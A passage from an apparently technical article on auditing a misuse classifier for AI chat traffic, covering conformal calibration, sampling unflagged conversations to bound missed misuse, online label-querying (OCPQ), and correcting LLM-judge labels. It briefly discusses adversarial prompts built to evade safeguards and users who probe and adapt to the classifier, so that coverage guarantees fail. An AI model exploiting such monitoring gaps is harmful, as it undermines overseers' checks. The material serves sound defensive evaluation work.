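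The minimum also gives poor prediction sets. With 86 examples, every set must include "harmful" if the classifier gives it at least as much probability as it gave the least suspicious-looking of the 86. If that conversation had p = 0.002, a large share of ordinary traffic could qualify. With 1,000 harmful examples, the threshold can leave out the 34 that fit worst. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they audited a model that recognizes 60 human actions, with a 90% target. A finite threshold required 74 examples per action. With 79, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, and with 149 they were still 2.25 times as large. (Ordinary calibration makes no promise that every class reaches its target at once.)

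### Searching the unflagged conversations

Reviewers usually read flagged conversations, since that is where most of the visible misuse is. Suppose 100,000 conversations include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 90 of these along with 4,995 harmless ones. Reviewers who read all 5,085 flagged conversations will find that 90 are harmful, a precision of 1.8%. They would find the same thing if the classifier had missed 10,000 harmful conversations instead of 10, so they can't tell from the flagged conversations alone how much misuse it misses.

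The 90 confirmed cases can't replace a random sample of misuse in the audit either. The classifier gave all of them a probability above the cutoff, so a threshold based on them would guarantee coverage only for misuse that the classifier already flags.

To estimate how much misuse the classifier misses, someone has to read conversations it did not flag. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 of the 94,915 unflagged conversations and find no misuse. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the share of misuse in the unflagged conversations is about 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%, which is about 95 misses. Since the classifier caught 90 cases, the reviewers have shown only that recall is at least 90 / (90 + 95), or about 49%, although the true figure is 90%.

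Even with ten misses among the unflagged conversations, about 73% of such samples would contain none of them. To show that recall is at least 80%, the reviewers would have to rule out 23 misses, which takes about 12,000 unflagged conversations without any misuse. But a sample that large would probably contain at least one of the ten misses, and the reviewers would then need an even larger sample.

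The same reading also gives a tight limit on the average error rate, β. The reviewers counted 4,995 false flags and can limit the misses to about 95, so β is at most 5,090 / 100,000, or 5.09%. A purely random sample of the same size, about 8,100 labels, would give a limit of about 5.4%. The operator can prove that the plain verdict is right at least 94.9% of the time and still not know whether the classifier catches more than half of the misuse.

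Reviewers can find missed misuse faster by reading more of the unflagged conversations with fairly high scores. The estimate remains valid if the operator records each conversation's chance of selection and weights its label by the inverse of that chance. This sampling helps when the classifier was unsure about the misuse it missed, but it can make the estimate less precise when the missed misuse has very low scores, because reviewers rarely read those conversations.

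### Labeling a stream as it arrives

All the guarantees above apply to the period that the operator sampled. Joar Skalse and colleagues' *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* gives a guarantee for a whole stream of traffic that may change at any point. The method, OCPQ, spreads its labels over the stream and receives no feedback on whether any of its prediction sets were right.

Before the stream starts, the operator chooses its length T, a target b, and a list of possible thresholds between 0 and 1. (The paper calls the target β, which here means the error rate.) A threshold of m puts a label in the set if its probability is within m of the top label's. A threshold of 0 therefore returns only the most probable label, and a threshold of 1 returns every label. For each new item, the method does the following:

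1. With probability T^(−1/3), it asks for the true label and returns no prediction set. This is a query.
2. After a query, it works out what every threshold on the list would have earned. A threshold earns nothing if its set would have missed the true label, and 1 − m(1 − b) if its set would have contained it, so tighter thresholds earn more.
3. It updates a running total for each threshold. If the threshold earned r, the total changes by 1 − (1 − r) / (query rate). On every item without a query, all totals rise by 1.
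4. If it didn't make a query, it picks a threshold at random, favoring those with high totals, and returns the corresponding set.

The rule in step 3 uses rare queries to represent the items without labels. At a query rate of 1%, an average of one item in every 100 is queried. A threshold that misses loses 99 points on that item and gains 1 point on each of the other 99, so its average score is zero, which is what a threshold earns if it always misses.

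For a million items, T^(−1/3) is 1%, so the method requests about 10,000 labels. Skalse and colleagues prove that expected coverage is at least

b − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

where M is the number of thresholds on the list. With six thresholds and a million items, the shortfall is 3.7 percentage points, so an operator who wants 90% coverage would set b to 93.7%. Queries count as misses in this formula, which makes the result slightly better than it looks. The items don't have to be exchangeable. The mix of conversations, the prevalence of misuse and even the policy can change halfway through, provided that the labels follow the policy in force.

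The guarantee holds on average over many runs of the method. For a single run, at 95% confidence, the shortfall grows to about 12 points. If traffic were stable, the same 10,000 labels would support ordinary conformal prediction with an error of only a few tenths of a point, so protecting against arbitrary change makes the guarantee much looser. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over the whole stream. Coverage could be poor for a week after a change, or for harmful conversations throughout, since 10,000 random labels include only about ten of them at a prevalence of 0.1%. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing which items to label doesn't improve the worst case.

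The test of OCPQ used WildGuardMix, a labeled collection of prompts that includes plainly worded ones and adversarial ones written to get around safeguards. A small classifier trained only on plain prompts sorted them into 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for types of risk. Its accuracy on a separate test set was 78.5% for plain prompts and 59.1% for adversarial ones.

On a stream of 6,404 adversarial prompts with b = 0.75, OCPQ reached 77.6% coverage with a list of eight thresholds and an average of 5.75 labels per set. With a list of 64 thresholds, it reached 72.1% coverage and averaged 2.99 labels. Both coverage figures are well above the roughly 54% and 48% that the formula guarantees for a stream this short. They are also well above the classifier's accuracy, but reaching them took larger sets. A set of three labels can easily contain both "safe" and a type of risk, which doesn't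 settle whether to flag the prompt.

Skalse and colleagues compared OCPQ, which queried about 5% of the prompts, with adaptive conformal inference, an established method that receives the true label after every prediction. Adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets at similar coverage, as expected, but they found the gap surprisingly small given how many fewer labels OCPQ used.

The proof assumes that someone chose the entire stream in advance. That person may know the classifier and the algorithm and may choose the hardest possible items, but can't react to what the algorithm does. Real users do react, as described earlier, so the guarantee doesn't extend to people who probe a classifier and adapt to its verdicts. The proof compares the algorithm with the best single threshold on the same stream, but when users react, a different threshold would have led to a different stream.

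Slow labels are another problem, because the basic method needs each label before the next item arrives. If labels can arrive up to n items late, Skalse and colleagues suggest running n copies of the method in rotation, which multiplies the shortfall by the cube root of n. At a million conversations a day, about 1,000 arrive while a reviewer spends a minute and a half labeling one. With that delay, the shortfall over a million conversations would rise from 3.7 to 37 points, and the number of labels from 10,000 to 100,000. More sophisticated ways of handling delays may do better. If a language model labeled each conversation in a second, only about 12 would arrive in that time and the shortfall would be about 8 points, but its labels are less reliable.

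### When a language model supplies the labels

Suppose an LLM judge labels the calibration data and mislabels a share ε of live conversations. Conformal prediction then guarantees that the prediction set contains the judge's label with probability at least 1 − α. The set can miss the true label only if it misses the judge's label or the judge is wrong, so it contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α − ε.

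This is Flechsig and Pilz's theorem with the judge in place of the classifier. Calibrating on predicted labels is the special case in which the classifier also serves as the judge and ε equals β. Sandoval and Topcu's judge disagreed with human labels on 7 to 8% of items, so a 95% target would guarantee only 87 to 88% coverage, which is lower than the 89.1% from 1,825 human labels and the classifier's own predictions.

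The actual loss may be much smaller. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) describes conditions under which coverage of imperfect labels carries over to the true ones. Roughly, the true labels have to fit the classifier's probabilities at least as well as the imperfect labels do. Random labeling mistakes usually meet this condition. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a method for deciding when an LLM judge should abstain from comparing two answers, tested random mistakes by flipping 5% to 20% of the calibration labels. The error rate stayed below its 10% limit and fell as more labels were flipped, because the method abstained more often. With 20% of the labels flipped, it often abstained on almost every comparison.

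If labeling mistakes are random and their rate is known, an operator can also correct for them. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) studies the case where a share ε of labels is replaced by labels drawn at random from all the classes. If there are two classes, each prediction set holds one label, and ε = 10%, then sets that cover 95% of the true labels will cover 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% of the noisy ones. An operator who wants 95% coverage of the true labels can therefore aim for 90.5% coverage of the noisy labels.

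An LLM judge's mistakes are unlikely to be this random. If the judge and the classifier both mistake a piece of slang for harmless gaming talk, the judge will mark the classifier's errors as correct. The measured error rate and the threshold will then both be too low, just as when the classifier supplies its own labels.

Asking the judge several times doesn't solve this. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) asked seven open-weight models whether an answer matched a reference answer, repeating the question ten times per item for a total of 52,500 judgments. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten replies carried as much information as only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that was wrong about an item tended to repeat the error. According to their statistical model, even unlimited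 repetition on that set would provide less information than two independent replies.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

An LLM judge can still reduce the number of human labels if people measure its errors. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference. The operator has the judge label a very large random sample and has people label a small one that the judge also labels. The estimate of the classifier's error rate is

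(error rate according to the judge, large sample) − (judge's error rate minus people's error rate, small sample)

Suppose the judge's labels differ from the classifier's on 11.3% of a million conversations. On 1,000 other conversations from the same traffic, they differ on 11.5%, but people find that the classifier was wrong on only 5.2%. The judge therefore overstates the error rate by about 6.3 points, and the corrected estimate is 11.3 − 6.3 = 5.0%. If both samples are random draws from the same traffic, this correction is right on average however bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes the estimate less precise.

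An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, uses the human labels to estimate how often the judge marks the classifier's mistakes as wrong and how often it marks correct verdicts as wrong. It then solves for the classifier's true error rate, using the same formula that converted the share of traffic flagged into the prevalence of misuse. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for large samples, this correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference. They also analyze a tuned version of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable.

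Their variance formulas show how many human labels each method needs to estimate a 5% error rate to within one point. The table assumes unlimited machine labels and a judge that is wrong equally often whether the classifier was right or wrong:

| Judge is wrong on | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of items | 400 | 380 | 330 |
| 7% of items | 3,380 | 2,540 | 1,190 |

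Without a judge, the operator needs 1,825 human labels. A judge that is wrong 1% of the time reduces this by about four fifths. With a judge that is wrong 7% of the time, the untuned methods need more than 1,825 labels, and only the tuned version needs fewer. As a rule of thumb, plain prediction-powered inference helps only if the judge is wrong less often than the classifier it is checking. Tenzer and colleagues note that the method helps mainly when unlabeled data is plentiful and the predictions are fairly accurate. If the judge tends to share the classifier's mistakes, even the tuned version will save less than the table suggests.

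Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the rate being estimated differs between the human-labeled sample and the traffic. The rates could differ, for example, if the human labels came from an old benchmark on which the classifier made more mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate in large samples provided that the judge's two error rates are the same in both places. This is the label-shift assumption applied to the judge, and nobody can check it without live labels. An operator who draws the human-labeled sample at random from current traffic avoids the problem and can use prediction-powered inference, which is more precise.

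The savings depend on the task. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, none of the judges gave a more precise estimate than estimating the quantity of interest directly from the same human labels. A small OpenAI model did give a more precise estimate on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

For very small samples, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes adding limits on how bad the judge can be. These limits make the estimates more precise, especially when human labels are scarce, but introduce a small bias. An operator who needs an upper bound on β would have to allow for this bias, which a bound from a plain random sample of human labels does not have.

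Machine labels help less with missed misuse, where the main problem is that harmful conversations are rare. A judge that is wrong on 1% of harmful and 1% of harmless conversations would label about 960 of the 94,915 unflagged conversations from the earlier example as harmful. Reviewers who read those 960 would probably find all ten misses, and they would read far fewer conversations than if they searched by random sampling.

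Even if reviewers also read 3,000 of the remaining 94,000 conversations and find no misuse, the classifier and the judge could still have missed up to about 94 harmful conversations. Together they have found 100, so their combined recall is at least 100 / 194, or about 52%. To claim the 99.9% that their individual error rates suggest, the operator would have to measure the judge's recall on misuse that the classifier misses, using a random sample of such misuse labeled by people.
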